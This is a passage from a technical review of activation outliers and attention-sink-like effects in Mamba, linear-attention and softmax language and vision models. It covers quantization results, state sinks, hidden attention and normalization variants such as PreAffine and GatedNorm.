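|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, as the "in" projection receives it | Pierro and Abreu: under 1% of channels, mostly the same across layers. Chen and colleagues: values up to about 25 in Mamba and 30 in Mamba-2 | Close |
| Inputs of the "x" and "out" projections | Pierro and Abreu: no regular pattern across layers. *LightMamba*: scattered across channels. Chen and colleagues: values up to about 600. Cho and colleagues: fixed channels whatever the image | Partial |
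| Inside the scan and gate | Chiang and colleagues: large scan outputs. Chen and colleagues: outlier channels and outlier states. Ramachandran and colleagues: channels that change between tokens. Kim and colleagues: differences between heads | Weak |

The findings in the first row are the most relevant to the dispute over what causes outliers. They are evidence against the view that softmax attention causes every outlier channel, but not against the narrower do-nothing argument.

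The "in" projection receives a normalized copy of the residual stream, so its input shows the stream only indirectly. In a model with 1,024 channels, such as the one Chen and colleagues appear to have plotted, RMSNorm cannot produce a value above 32 before it applies its learned weights. If the weight for an outlier channel is 1, an input value of 25 means that this channel holds about 61% of the vector's squared length. The outlier would then substantially shrink the other channels, to about 0.62 times the size they would have without it. If the learned weight is 5, the normalized value before weighting is only 5, and the channel holds about 2% of the squared length. A plot of the residual stream before normalization would show how large the channel's share is.

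The findings in the other two rows need less explanation because the convolution, SiLU, state update and output gate inside the block all treat channels separately, unlike the layers that read and write the residual stream. *LightMamba* reports that activations can be rotated to remove outliers at the input and output projections, with the weights adjusted to compensate, but that rotating the hidden state changes the result. An outlier that lines up with one channel inside the block therefore doesn't need a special cause such as the Adam optimizer.

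The fixed channels in Vim are harder to classify. They resemble transformer outliers in that they don't depend on the image, but they appear after the gate, where multiplication could have produced them. Large weights for x or for the gate in those channels would produce outliers there for every image.

### What quantization studies leave open

Quantization researchers want to know where rounding fails, and they often omit data that a study of causes would need, most commonly information about tokens. Pierro and Abreu report only one maximum per channel over a whole set of texts, so some of the outlier channels they found at the "in" projection could contain massive activations. That would matter for the do-nothing argument, and Mamba is known to treat some boundary tokens differently (the "state sink" effect).

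Chen and colleagues' plots show every token and channel separately, but only for the last layer. Chiang and colleagues also use the last layer in their comparison with Llama, and they use only one text. In transformers, outliers near the output can have a separate role in predicting frequent words, so the last layer may not be typical of the rest of the network.

The papers also use different standards for what counts as an outlier. Pierro and Abreu apply a numerical rule, while several others rely mainly on plots. Ramachandran and colleagues set a threshold as part of their quantization method, so their outliers are the channels that need extra bits. A claim that one model has more outliers than another is reliable only if the same researchers measured both models the same way.

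A loss of accuracy after quantization cannot replace measuring the activations, because large activations are only one possible cause. Pierro and Abreu attribute Mamba's difficulties to activation outliers, but the results in their appendix are more varied. The table gives accuracy on LAMBADA after they quantized the linear layers to 8 bits.

| Model | Full precision | Weights quantized | Weights and activations quantized |
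|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 44.3% | 42.5% | 5.7% |
| Mamba-370M | 55.6% | 54.9% | 16.6% |
| Mamba-790M | 61.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 65.0% | 64.4% | 63.1% |

In the two smallest models, quantizing the activations caused the accuracy loss. In Mamba-790M, quantizing the weights was enough to cause it, which fits Xu and colleagues' discovery of outliers in Mamba's weights. In Mamba-1.4B, neither step reduced accuracy much. These differences do not follow model size, and they show that we can infer little about activations from final accuracy.

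The token most affected by rounding error can also differ from the token whose large values cause it. Vim uses a class token to collect information for its final prediction, and this token's activations are much smaller than those of the image patches. When Cho and colleagues quantized Vim's projections but kept the class token at 16 bits, accuracy recovered from 57.8% to 73.6%. Most of the loss had come from rounding the class token's small values with steps wide enough for the patches' large ones.

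Large outliers do not always add much quantization error. Kim and colleagues found pronounced outliers in the scan's input after scaling it by the decay factor, but the error hardly increased because most other values were close to zero and lost little in rounding.

The most striking mismatch concerns the two ends of the block. Kim and colleagues quantized Mamba-2 2.7B in stages, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations:

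| Parts quantized | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| "in" projection | 63.6% |
| "in" projection and scan | 58.4% |
| "in" projection, scan and "out" projection | 54.6% |

Quantizing the "in" projection lowered performance by only 0.2 points, while also quantizing the "out" projection lowered it by a further 3.8. In Pierro and Abreu's experiment, zeroing the outliers at "in" was catastrophic, while zeroing those at "out" lowered performance by 1.8 points. The models differ, and the effect of each stage may depend on the order of quantization. Still, the comparison suggests that the outliers that matter most to the model are not the ones that are hardest to quantize. A list of the hardest tensors to quantize would emphasize the scan and the "out" projection over the channels that most resemble transformer outliers.

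Comparisons with transformers are also loose. Chiang and colleagues compared sensitivity to quantization in Mamba 2.8B and Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of the same size. Mamba was most sensitive to quantizing x and y, while quantizing the tensors in Pythia's attention layers had little effect. This comparison is useful for engineering, but it doesn't show whether the two models' residual streams have similar outlier channels. To test that, researchers would need to apply the same definition of an outlier at the same place in two matched models.

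The papers' agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of them studied the same models. Pierro and Abreu, Chiang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Chen and Hemani all used the Mamba language models released with the original architecture, and most of the vision studies used Vim. When several groups find outliers in the same trained weights, they confirm that the measurement is sound but don't show that a newly trained Mamba would develop the same outliers.

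Results also vary between vision models. When Xu and colleagues applied simple 8-bit rounding, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 37.4% in the smallest Vim, but only from 81.7% to 80.3% in a small version of Mamba-ND, which scans the image in alternating directions. Much of that difference must come from something other than the basic Mamba design.

The ablation by Pierro and Abreu partly answers one of these objections. It directly tests what outliers do for the model, without relying on rounding errors, and its result is clear for the "in" projection. It cannot identify the responsible tokens or show how the outliers arose. The quantization methods here all start from a trained model, so they leave open whether a different optimizer or normalization layer would have prevented the outliers.

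## First-token and boundary-token effects in Mamba

Mamba has no softmax attention, but it may still process the first token and other boundary tokens differently from other tokens. If it does, it is a less clean control for the effects of softmax attention than it seems, because an extreme value at the first token could have a cause that exists only in Mamba. Two studies from 2026 report such effects in Mamba language models and compare them to attention sinks, but neither measured how large the residual stream becomes at these tokens. Studies of vision models did, but only as the norm of the whole vector.

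### Hidden attention

Mamba's state update looks unlike attention, but it also produces a weighted sum over earlier tokens. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed this by starting from an empty state and substituting each state into the next. For one channel, leaving out the direct path D, the weight of token j in the output at token i is

wᵢⱼ = Cᵢ · exp(A × (Δⱼ₊₁ + … + Δᵢ)) · ΔⱼBⱼ

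Here ΔⱼBⱼ measures how strongly token j enters the state, and the exponential is the fraction that remains at token i. Ali and colleagues call these weights hidden attention. *LaTIM* (2025) derives a similar form for Mamba-2.

Mamba does not apply a softmax to these weights, so they can add up to any number, and they can be negative because B and C can have either sign. Each channel also has its own weights, so a token does not receive a single amount of attention from a layer.

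The table shows the weights at the third token of a three-token text, for a channel with one state entry. A is −1, B is 1 at the first two tokens and −1 at the third, and C₃ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Step sizes | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.46 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 2.45 |
| 3, 3, 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.71 | −0.10 | 2.75 |
| 3, 0.1, 0.1, with C₃ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

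In the first row, a large step size at the first token makes that token dominate, much like an attention sink. In the second row, a large step size at token 2 erases most of the first token and replaces it with token 2. Gu and Dao expected Mamba to use such resets at boundaries, such as those between unrelated documents. The last row shows that the channel doesn't need a sink to output nothing.

A first token can also receive a large weight simply because the state starts empty. Gu and Dao proved that with one state entry, A = −1 and B = 1, their update becomes a running average:

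hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

The gate g lies between 0 and 1. If g is 0.05 at every token, the weights sum to only 0.40 after ten tokens. If g is 0.95 at the first token and 0.05 afterwards, they sum to 0.97, including 0.60 for the first token. Opening the gate at the first token therefore fills the state quickly and gives that token a large weight.

### The state sink

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found that Mamba's step-size gate opens unusually far on the first token and on newlines. They call this the state sink. To find the channels responsible, they measured each channel's average input to the gate on four classes of token, including first tokens, newlines and punctuation. A channel passed the threshold for a class if this average was at least 0.5 higher than on other tokens. First-token specialists were the channels that passed it only for first tokens.

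In Mamba-2, the channels of a head share one step size, so Jiang and Zhang classified whole heads.

| Model | Unit | First-token specialists | Units that respond to exactly two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | Channel | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Mamba 370M | Channel | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Mamba 1.4B | Channel | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Mamba 2.8B | Channel | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Mamba-2 130M | Head | 4.9% | 13.4% |
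| Mamba-2 1.3B | Head | 8.2% | 26.9% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | Head | 5.0% | 35.4% |

These averages cover layers that differ widely. In the smallest Mamba, 76% of the channels in the first layer were specialists, compared with 0.5% in the median layer. In the largest, specialists made up only 10% of the first layer but 92.9% of another. Outlier channels in the residual stream are far rarer, at under 1% in Pierro and Abreu's measurements, so they cannot be the same group as the specialists.

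Jiang and Zhang then closed the output gates of all specialist channels and measured the model's loss on the first eight tokens after the start marker. Compared with closing the gates of the same number of random channels, this raised the loss by 3.76 nats in Mamba 130M and 2.13 nats in Mamba 2.8B. An extra 2.13 nats means the model gives the correct token about an eighth of the probability it otherwise would, on average. Holding the gates open at a constant value raised the loss far more, by 26.6 and 19.9 nats. The gates may normally suppress these channels at many tokens, which would give Mamba a direct way to do nothing.

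The results for Mamba-2 were harder to interpret. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, Jiang and Zhang compared the 254 specialist heads with a second set of 254 chosen for high activation. The sets shared only 13 heads, yet disabling the specialists raised the loss on early tokens by 1.70 nats and disabling the second set raised it by 2.40. The shared heads do not fully explain these effects, because when Jiang and Zhang left them out, at least one of the remaining sets still had a clear effect in every comparison. Heads that respond strongly to the first token are therefore not the only ones that matter for early tokens.

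They also changed the step size alone. In the two larger Mamba-2 models, this changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In the original Mamba, replacing the specialists' step sizes with their median raised the loss on early tokens by 0.30 nats at 130M and 0.39 at 2.8B, while suppressing their output raised it by 3.97 and 1.87. The specialists clearly matter, but most of their effect on early tokens doesn't seem to come from the unusual opening of the gate that defines the state sink.

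The specialists also affect tasks well beyond the start of a text. Mamba 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B passed all 30 trials of retrieving a fact from a 1,024-token text, but failed every trial with the specialists disabled. Disabling random units caused no failures. Disabling non-specialists with strong gate activations, a stricter control, left retrieval intact in Mamba-2 but destroyed it in Mamba, so the failure in Mamba is not specific to first-token channels.

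Jiang and Zhang contrast these units with attention sinks, which models can lose without much harm if they have another way to output nothing. Their comparison with Pythia transformers weakens this contrast. Disabling the heads that attend strongly to the first token raised the loss of Pythia-2.8B by 1.58 nats more than disabling random heads did, which is not far below the figure for Mamba 2.8B. A head with a sink can be useful at other tokens, as can a specialist channel in Mamba.

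Jiang and Zhang ranked units by four other measures of sink-like behavior, including one based on the activation outliers that Quamba clips, and compared the units each measure selected with their specialists. They expected at least three of the four to agree well, with a Jaccard index (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either set) above 0.4. The values were between 0.07 and 0.15, when chance alone would give about 0.05.

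At this overlap, two sets of 100 channels out of 1,000 would share 13 to 26, compared with 10 by chance. The state sink and activation outliers therefore occur mostly in different channels. But the Quamba measure applies to the scan's input, inside the block, so the low overlap doesn't rule out massive activations in the residual stream at the same tokens.

### First-token attraction

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical argument to link the first token more directly to large values in single channels. It treats a deep Mamba model as a continuous process in which each token's vector moves gradually from layer to layer. For a simplified model, the paper proves that the first token's vector ends up pointing along a single channel. Under different simplifications, it proves that later tokens' vectors move toward the first token's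 direction or its exact opposite.

| Assumption | First token ends on one channel | Later tokens follow the first |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | Always of length 1 | Always of length 1 |
| Parts of the block | State update, normalization and residual addition only | The same |
| Weights | Identical in every layer | Identical in every layer, or quickly approaching fixed values |
| Step size | Each channel's depends only on its own value | The same for all channels, as is the decay rate |
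| B and C | C · B is positive for every token vector | The matrix that links B and C is symmetric, and C · B is positive at the first token |
| Starting point | All channels nonzero, one larger than the rest | Almost any |
| Movement of the first token | Toward the largest channel's axis | None |

The first theorem works through a feedback loop. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so each layer adds only a rescaled copy of it. Under the theorem's assumptions, a channel with a larger value gets a larger step size and therefore grows faster. Normalization keeps the vector's length at 1, so the other channels shrink. If y is the vector, the relative growth rate of channel d is proportional to

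Δ_d − (sum over all channels k of y_k² × Δ_k)

If two channels have values 0.8 and 0.6, their step sizes are 1.17 and 1.04, and the sum of the step sizes weighted by the squared values is 1.12. The larger channel grows at a rate of 0.05 and the smaller one shrinks at a rate of 0.09, until only the larger one is left.

The two theorems cannot be combined, because the first requires a separate step size for each channel and the second assumes a shared one, under which the first token does not move. No proof therefore covers a first token that moves to one channel's axis and attracts the later tokens. Simulations with random weights, which drop most of these assumptions, do support this combined behavior. In one, 94 of 100 first-token trajectories ended at a single channel's axis, and in others the later tokens mostly gathered near the first.

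Nguyen and colleagues also ran 64 sequences through simplified Mamba-2 blocks with identical weights, without the convolution, the input and output projections or the activation functions. Most first tokens ended with only one entry above 0.0001. This is an extreme case of what happens with a massive activation, where one channel dominates the vector. A full model could behave differently because its input and output projections mix the channels at every layer, which could break the feedback loop.

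They then measured hidden attention in a trained language model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. They sampled 200 channels per layer and used 170 texts of 16 tokens each. For each channel, they computed the average weight that later tokens gave the first token, and counted the channel as having a sink if this exceeded 0.3. The share of channels with a sink rose with depth, and the first position scored higher than any other.

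Hidden-attention weights need not sum to one, so this measure depends on their overall scale. If every weight in a layer doubled, more channels would pass 0.3 even though the first token's relative share had not changed. Nguyen and colleagues' maps of the effect have a similar problem, because they first put the weights through a softmax. Weights of 0.02 and 0.002 then appear as 50.4% and 49.6%, while 5 and 0.5 appear as 98.9% and 1.1%, although the ratio is ten to one in both cases. Part of the apparent increase with depth could therefore come from larger weights overall. The comparison between positions is more convincing, because larger weights overall would affect every token.

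A large weight on early tokens can also reflect ordinary memory of their content, unlike an attention sink, which receives attention regardless of its content. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-7B lists of short statements and asked it to complete one of them. It recalled the first and last statements better than those in the middle. They identified channels whose state decays very slowly and, in three layers, stopped these channels from carrying the first statement forward. Recall of that statement fell sharply, while the same intervention on random channels had little effect.

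The empty initial state may also contribute. When Airlangga and colleagues filled one layer's state with random values before the text began, recall in the middle improved and the advantage of the early positions shrank. This agrees with the running-average example, where the first token gains weight because the state is still empty.

Not every measurement of hidden attention shows a preference for the first token. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2024) scaled the hidden-attention weights in *Hymba* to sum to one and found that its state-space heads focused more on the current token. But Hymba also contains softmax attention and places 128 learned tokens before every text, and either could take over the role of a sink.

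### High-norm tokens in vision models

The norm of a token is the length of its vector. In vision transformers, some patches of plain background have much larger norms than the rest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposes fixing this by adding registers, which are extra learned tokens with no image content. In a model with four registers, only the registers had high norms.

*Mamba-R* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found high-norm background tokens in Vim, which has no softmax attention. Token norms were below 100 in the early layers, but the outliers averaged over 4,000 by layer 23. Even the smallest Vim had these outliers, whereas in vision transformers they appear mainly in larger models. This is strong evidence that a network can produce tokens with very large activations without softmax attention.

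However, a token can have a high norm without having a massive activation. The base-sized Vim has 768 channels, so a norm of 4,000 could come from a magnitude of about 144 in every channel, with none standing out. Wang and colleagues report norms, not individual channel values, so their results don't show whether the high-norm tokens have massive activations.

These tokens also hold useful information. When Wang and colleagues classified images using the average of only the 5% of tokens with the highest norms, accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 81.1% using all tokens and 79.3% using the 80% with the lowest norms. The model seems to store information about the whole image in background patches. In the do-nothing argument, by contrast, a sink token is useful because it contributes almost nothing.

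Wang and colleagues then spaced 12 registers evenly among the patches, since Mamba reads an image in sequence and a token's position affects what information it can collect. The number of high-norm outliers fell, and accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.9% in the base-sized model. However, the new model also made its final prediction from the registers, so we cannot attribute the gain to the drop in outliers alone.

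Later work suggests that the state update is not the cause in every design. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, studied VMamba, which combines state-space layers with feed-forward blocks. Its highest-norm tokens were also in the background, but their norms formed the upper end of a smooth distribution rather than a separate group. The pattern remained after Yu and Park removed the state-space scan and retrained the model, so at least in VMamba, high norms in the background need neither softmax attention nor a state-space scan. VMamba's high-norm tokens were also less useful for classification than Vim's, since accuracy improved as Yu and Park included more of the other tokens.

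### One phenomenon or several

These findings could mean that sinks are a general phenomenon that does not need softmax, or that several different effects are being called by the same name. The table shows how much the measurements differ.

| Effect | What the researchers measured | Large values in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sink in transformers | Share of softmax attention | Measured, and usually present at the same token |
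| State sink in Mamba and Mamba-2 | Input to the step-size gate | Not measured |
| First-token attraction in Falcon-Mamba-7B | Hidden-attention weights | Not measured |
| High-norm tokens in Vim and VMamba | Length of the token's vector | Large in Vim, but not measured by channel |

The case for a general phenomenon rests mainly on the fact that massive activations in transformers tend to occur at first tokens and delimiters, much the same places as the state sink. Sun and colleagues attribute the regularity of the first token to the fact that it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. The first token in Mamba is similarly isolated, because the state is empty when the model processes it. This isolation does not depend on softmax, and it could make the first token a convenient place for a constant value in either architecture.

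Unlike softmax, though, a step-size gate can open at one token without a trade-off between tokens, as Jiang and Zhang point out. The gate also doesn't need an extreme input. With A = −1, an input of about 4.6 erases 99% of the old state, however long the text is, while a softmax sink needs a wider score gap as the text grows. Mamba therefore has little need for a massive activation to produce its state sink.

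For language models, the evidence suggests that these are different phenomena. The state sink and the outliers in the scan's input mostly involve different channels, and at least some of the weight on early tokens is memory of their content. The vision results are better evidence that softmax is unnecessary, but they concern tokens that store information rather than ones that help a layer do nothing.

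A direct test would be to record every channel of the residual stream at first tokens, newlines and ordinary tokens in a pure Mamba language model such as Falcon-Mamba-7B. If massive activations appeared at the first token, that would show they don't require softmax. They might still have a different cause from those in transformers, such as the feedback loop that Nguyen and colleagues describe. Researchers could check whether that loop is the cause by retraining the model with a single step size for all channels, which would remove the loop.

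## Softmax and linear attention compared in matched models

Replacing softmax attention with linear attention removes massive activations from a language model but leaves outlier channels in its residual stream. Qiu, Huang and colleagues, led from Alibaba's Qwen team, found this by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and varying parts of the design. Their study is the closest to a controlled experiment on this question.

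### Peak activations with and without softmax

The table gives the largest activation in several of these models. Its last three rows are further tests, explained below.

| Model | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 6,000 | Baseline |
| Hybrid of softmax and linear attention | 1,100 or 1,800 | – |
| Linear attention | 510 | – |
| Linear attention, with a gate after each normalization layer | 110 | Slightly lower than without the gate |
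| Softmax attention, with a pointwise function instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 0.259 above baseline |
| Softmax attention, with a sigmoid in the feed-forward gate | 1,300 | 0.011 above baseline |

The paper's text and table give different figures for the hybrid, but both fall between those of the two pure models.

The linear model's remaining peak of 510 comes from fixed channels that have large values at nearly every token. The extreme values at a few special tokens, which characterize massive activations, are gone. Qiu, Huang and colleagues call these outlier channels in the residual stream "residual sinks", by analogy with attention sinks. Because 510 is above the usual threshold of 100 for massive activations, someone who recorded only the peak could easily have reported massive activations in a linear-attention model.

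This is what the do-nothing argument predicts, since it explains massive activations but not outlier channels.

The two kinds of outlier also occur together. DeepSeek-V3, a large softmax model, has both attention sinks and residual sinks, and its start-of-text token has a different activation pattern from the other tokens. Qiu, Huang and colleagues gated the output of the softmax layers in a hybrid with 24.6 billion parameters. This suppressed the massive activations, but channel 304 stayed large at every token.

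*From Attention to Activation* had earlier found the opposite pattern in a small GPT-2. Replacing Adam with OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis sharply at ordinary tokens but only slightly at the first token.

| Change to the model | Massive activations | Outlier channels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention instead of softmax | Gone | Remain |
| Gate on the output of softmax attention | Suppressed | Remain |
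| OrthoAdam instead of Adam, in GPT-2 | Remain | Much weaker |
| Pointwise function instead of RMSNorm | Gone | Gone |

The outlier channels remained in the first row, which suggests that they are not a by-product of massive activations. Massive activations did not weaken in the third row, so they are probably not just the extreme end of whatever produces outlier channels. The third-row result is less secure, because OrthoAdam alone did not have the same effect in a Llama-style model.

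### Taking away the shared divisor

Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested whether outliers depend on the shared divisor in RMSNorm by replacing that layer with DynamicTanh, which passes each channel separately through an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. A large value in one channel then doesn't affect the others. The peak activation fell from 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose by 0.259, or about 30% in perplexity.

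The same replacement also cut the peak sharply in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter softmax model, but perplexity did not get worse (10.0, compared with 10.1 for the ordinary model). Both studies therefore link outliers to normalization, but the claim that models need the outliers to perform well does not hold for Sun and colleagues' model.

Learning rates may explain the difference. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, about 14 times the rate that Sun and colleagues used. DynamicTanh worked best at about half the baseline's rate, and the model became stable at the full rate only after the researchers added a gate to its attention output. A second gate, placed after DynamicTanh, narrowed the loss gap from 0.084 to 0.018. Outliers might therefore matter most at high learning rates, though the two studies also differ in model size and data.

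DynamicTanh changes the divisor, but it also has a curve that levels off. Raising a channel's value from 50 to 500 barely changes the output, so training is less likely to produce large values for any purpose. The drop in the peak fits the rescaling explanation, but it would also occur if outliers were useful simply because they are large.

The researchers also kept RMSNorm and clipped the outliers directly, which harmed training, so the large values are useful while RMSNorm is present. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference talk, describes them as "rescaling factors rather than direct semantic contributors". The clipping result alone does not establish that the outliers act as rescaling factors, because clipping would also harm training if later layers used the outliers' values directly.

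### Giving the model another way to rescale

Better evidence comes from models that have another way to rescale their activations. If the purpose of outliers is to rescale activations, they should be smaller in these models.

The first such change, PreAffine, multiplies each channel by a learned weight before RMSNorm computes the divisor. A model can then give one channel a large weight instead of a large activation. In one trained model, the largest of these weights was 7.19, so a value of 28 in that channel affected the divisor as much as 200 would without the weight. In a 2-billion-parameter model, PreAffine lowered the peak from 2,800 to 640 and the loss by 0.003. In the 24.6-billion-parameter hybrid, it lowered the peak from 1,960 to 988, and no single channel stood out at every token any more.

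The second change, GatedNorm, adds a gate after each normalization layer. If y is the normalized vector, the layer outputs

y × sigmoid(W₂ · swish(W₁ · y))

where swish is another name for SiLU. W₁ compresses the vector to 16 numbers and W₂ expands it again, giving one gate value between 0 and 1 for each channel. In the 2-billion-parameter model this adds 3.7 million weights, or about 0.2%. In the linear-attention model, it cut the peak from 510 to 110 and slightly lowered the loss. It also reduced both figures in softmax and hybrid models that already had gated attention.

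A simpler version of GatedNorm computes one gate value per token and applies it to all channels. It reduced the outlier channels about as much as the full version. This is the most informative result in the paper because an outlier also scales all the other channels by one number, by increasing the normalization divisor. The single gate barely improved performance, however. Improving it further required a separate gate for each channel, which can scale channels by different amounts, while an outlier scales the others equally.

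When each channel had its own gate, replacing the gate's sigmoid with tanh, SiLU or no activation function made the outliers unstable during training. With one gate per token, the same replacements made training diverge.

Replacing the SiLU in the feed-forward layers' SwiGLU with a sigmoid, whose output cannot exceed 1, lowered the softmax model's peak from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised its loss by 0.011. Once both versions had GatedNorm, the sigmoid version was slightly better. Qiu, Huang and colleagues conclude that SwiGLU's usual advantage comes mainly from making outliers easier to produce. If so, the network makes large values through SwiGLU's multiplication, and training favors them because of rescaling.

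PreAffine moves the large values into the weights and the computation inside the normalization layer, while GatedNorm reduces the need for them. Tests with 4-bit weights and activations reflect this difference. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks for the 24.6-billion-parameter hybrid.

| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 52.7 | 51.2 | 1.5 |
| With PreAffine | 53.0 | 50.2 | 2.8 |
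| With GatedNorm | 54.8 | 53.6 | 1.2 |

PreAffine had the smaller residual-stream activations but lost the most accuracy when quantized, another case where smaller outliers did not mean less accuracy loss.

### Small weights on the outlier channels

The normalization weight of 0.004 mentioned earlier belongs to channel 304, whose weight is unusually small in every layer of the ordinary model. The model thus produces a large value, uses it to increase the divisor, and then removes nearly all of it before the next layer. With PreAffine, the channel weighted by 7.19 before normalization has a weight of 0.06 afterwards. With GatedNorm, even the most unusual weight is 0.73, as we would expect if the model no longer has a large value to scale down.

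The proof of the earlier bound on the size of the normalized vector takes four steps:

1. Division by the root mean square gives the vector a mean square of 1.
2. If the outlier makes up a share r² of the vector's squared length, it also makes up r² of this mean square, and the other channels make up 1 − r².
3. The learned weights then multiply each channel. If the outlier's weight is at most ε times the largest weight, its part shrinks to at most ε²r². The other part stays at or below 1 − r². Both are in units of the largest weight squared.
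4. Adding the two parts and taking the square root gives the bound.

As the outlier grows, r² approaches 1 and the bound falls toward ε. The bound therefore allows the output to shrink by up to 250-fold with a weight of 0.004, and by up to about 17-fold with a weight of 0.06.

The bound describes what rescaling could achieve, but how much a given outlier actually rescales depends on the size of the other channels, which can't be inferred from a peak activation. The next table applies the earlier RMSNorm formula to a single outlier among 2,048 channels, the width of these models.

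| Typical size of the other channels | Their scale with an outlier of 510 | Their scale with an outlier of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

If the other channels were around 1, even the outlier of 110 in the gated linear model would shrink them to less than half. If they were around 50, neither outlier would shrink them much. Reporting each outlier's share of the squared length would show how much it shrinks the other channels.

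In a 2,048-channel model, a normalized value cannot exceed about 45, and multiplying by a weight of 0.004 would reduce even that to 0.18. Zeroing a channel with values this small should hardly matter, but Pierro and Abreu ruined a small Mamba model by zeroing its outliers after normalization. Residual sinks and Mamba's outlier channels may therefore occur in the same place but have partly different uses.

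### Gated linear attention during 4-bit training

Dong and colleagues followed outliers throughout training instead of measuring them at the end. They mainly compared GLA-1.3B, which uses gated linear attention, with Qwen3-1.7B, which uses softmax. They trained both designs from scratch on the same selection of text with the same tokenizer, and studied how each responded to NVFP4, a 4-bit number format.

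They conclude that linear attention has lighter tails, meaning fewer extreme values. Their strongest evidence comes from a wider comparison of trained models. Linear-attention and state-space models, including Mamba, had per-channel kurtosis below 10, while Qwen2.5, an older softmax model, exceeded 30 in its attention projections.

In the closer comparison with Qwen3, the difference is clear for weights but not for activations. Excess kurtosis of the weights leveled off near 1.1 in GLA and above 2 in Qwen3. Activation kurtosis was volatile in both, with repeated spikes in Qwen3 and fewer but sharper ones in GLA.

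Large local values also persisted in every architecture. Dong and colleagues found some 16-by-16 blocks of activations with very high kurtosis even where the tensor as a whole looked moderate. This matters for NVFP4, which scales each small block separately to fit its largest value into a 4-bit format. The largest number in that format is 6 and the smallest positive one is 0.5, so values below 0.05 round to zero when the largest value in the block is 1.2, and values below 0.5 round to zero when it is 12.

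Both architectures ended up with "hot channels", Dong and colleagues' term for channels with persistently large values. About 5 to 8% of channels caused more than 60% of the quantization error. Correcting the rounding errors in a fixed set of hot channels, and keeping a few sensitive layers at higher precision, reduced the gap between GLA's loss and that of 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.59%.

Most of the persistent channels were in gates and output projections, which lie inside the layers, so they are not necessarily residual sinks. Their presence in GLA shows that large values can settle in fixed channels without softmax, but it is weaker evidence about the residual stream than Qiu, Huang and colleagues' measurements.

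The gate that controls how much of the old state survives has the most extreme values, with inputs that typically range from about −120 to 80 and peaks as high as 350. Much of the negative range comes from one design choice. GLA computes the share of the state to keep as

share kept = sigmoid(gate input)^(1/16)

The exponent keeps the share close to 1 for most inputs, which helps the model retain information but means that it needs more extreme inputs to discard it. The table compares these inputs with those an ordinary sigmoid would need.

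| Share of the state kept | Input needed in GLA | Input needed with a plain sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −110.5 | −6.9 |
| 10% | −36.8 | −2.2 |
| 50% | −11.1 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.5 | 2.2 |
| 99.9% | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Linear attention does not inherently need an input of −110, since a plain sigmoid would reset the state at −6.9. The positive values are harder to explain. Dong and colleagues suggest that the optimizer keeps raising the input for tiny gains in memory. But an input of 10 already keeps 98.8% of the state over 4,096 tokens, so raising it to 80 would add little, and the gradient beyond 10 is very small.

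GLA's keys are also large, at around 300, compared with about 50 for its queries. The researchers attribute this partly to the implementation, which scales down the queries but not the keys, so the keys grow to compensate. Neither the gate nor the keys provide evidence about superposition.

The choice of attention also seems to affect the feed-forward layers. SwiGLU amplifies more strongly when its two weight vectors are more closely aligned. Their alignment increased during training in both models but was higher in Qwen3, so a softmax model may produce larger outliers even in feed-forward layers of the same design.

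### How closely the models match

Besides softmax, the main difference between the models is gating. Qiu, Huang and colleagues list their linear-attention model among those with gated attention, but the softmax baseline, whose activations peak at 6,000, has no gate. Earlier experiments found that a gate on softmax attention can remove most massive activations by itself, so this comparison does not show that linear attention alone caused the drop from 6,000 to 510.

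Su and colleagues separated the two factors in small hybrid models. Removing the output gates from the linear-attention layers made the activation peaks only moderately larger, while adding gates to the softmax layers made them much smaller. The gates in linear-attention layers therefore don't seem to be what keeps activations small, but a purely linear model may respond differently because it has no softmax layers.

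The gating difference does little to weaken the do-nothing argument, because a layer can output zero either through a gate or through weights that need not sum to one. It does make it harder to tell which of the two was responsible.

Training settings can also change the peak. In Sun and colleagues' softmax models, varying the learning rate moved it between 1,447 and 3,818, and removing weight decay raised it to 12,275, while perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 11.8. The twelvefold gap between softmax and linear attention is larger than any of these effects, but a twofold gap between two architectures would mean little unless they were trained with the same settings.

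Outlier size also changes during training, so comparing models at different stages could produce a large difference that has nothing to do with attention. In the softmax model with SwiGLU, the peak exceeded 40,000 at some point in training but ended at 6,000. In the 24.6-billion-parameter hybrid, outliers grew quickly at first and then shrank as the learning rate fell.

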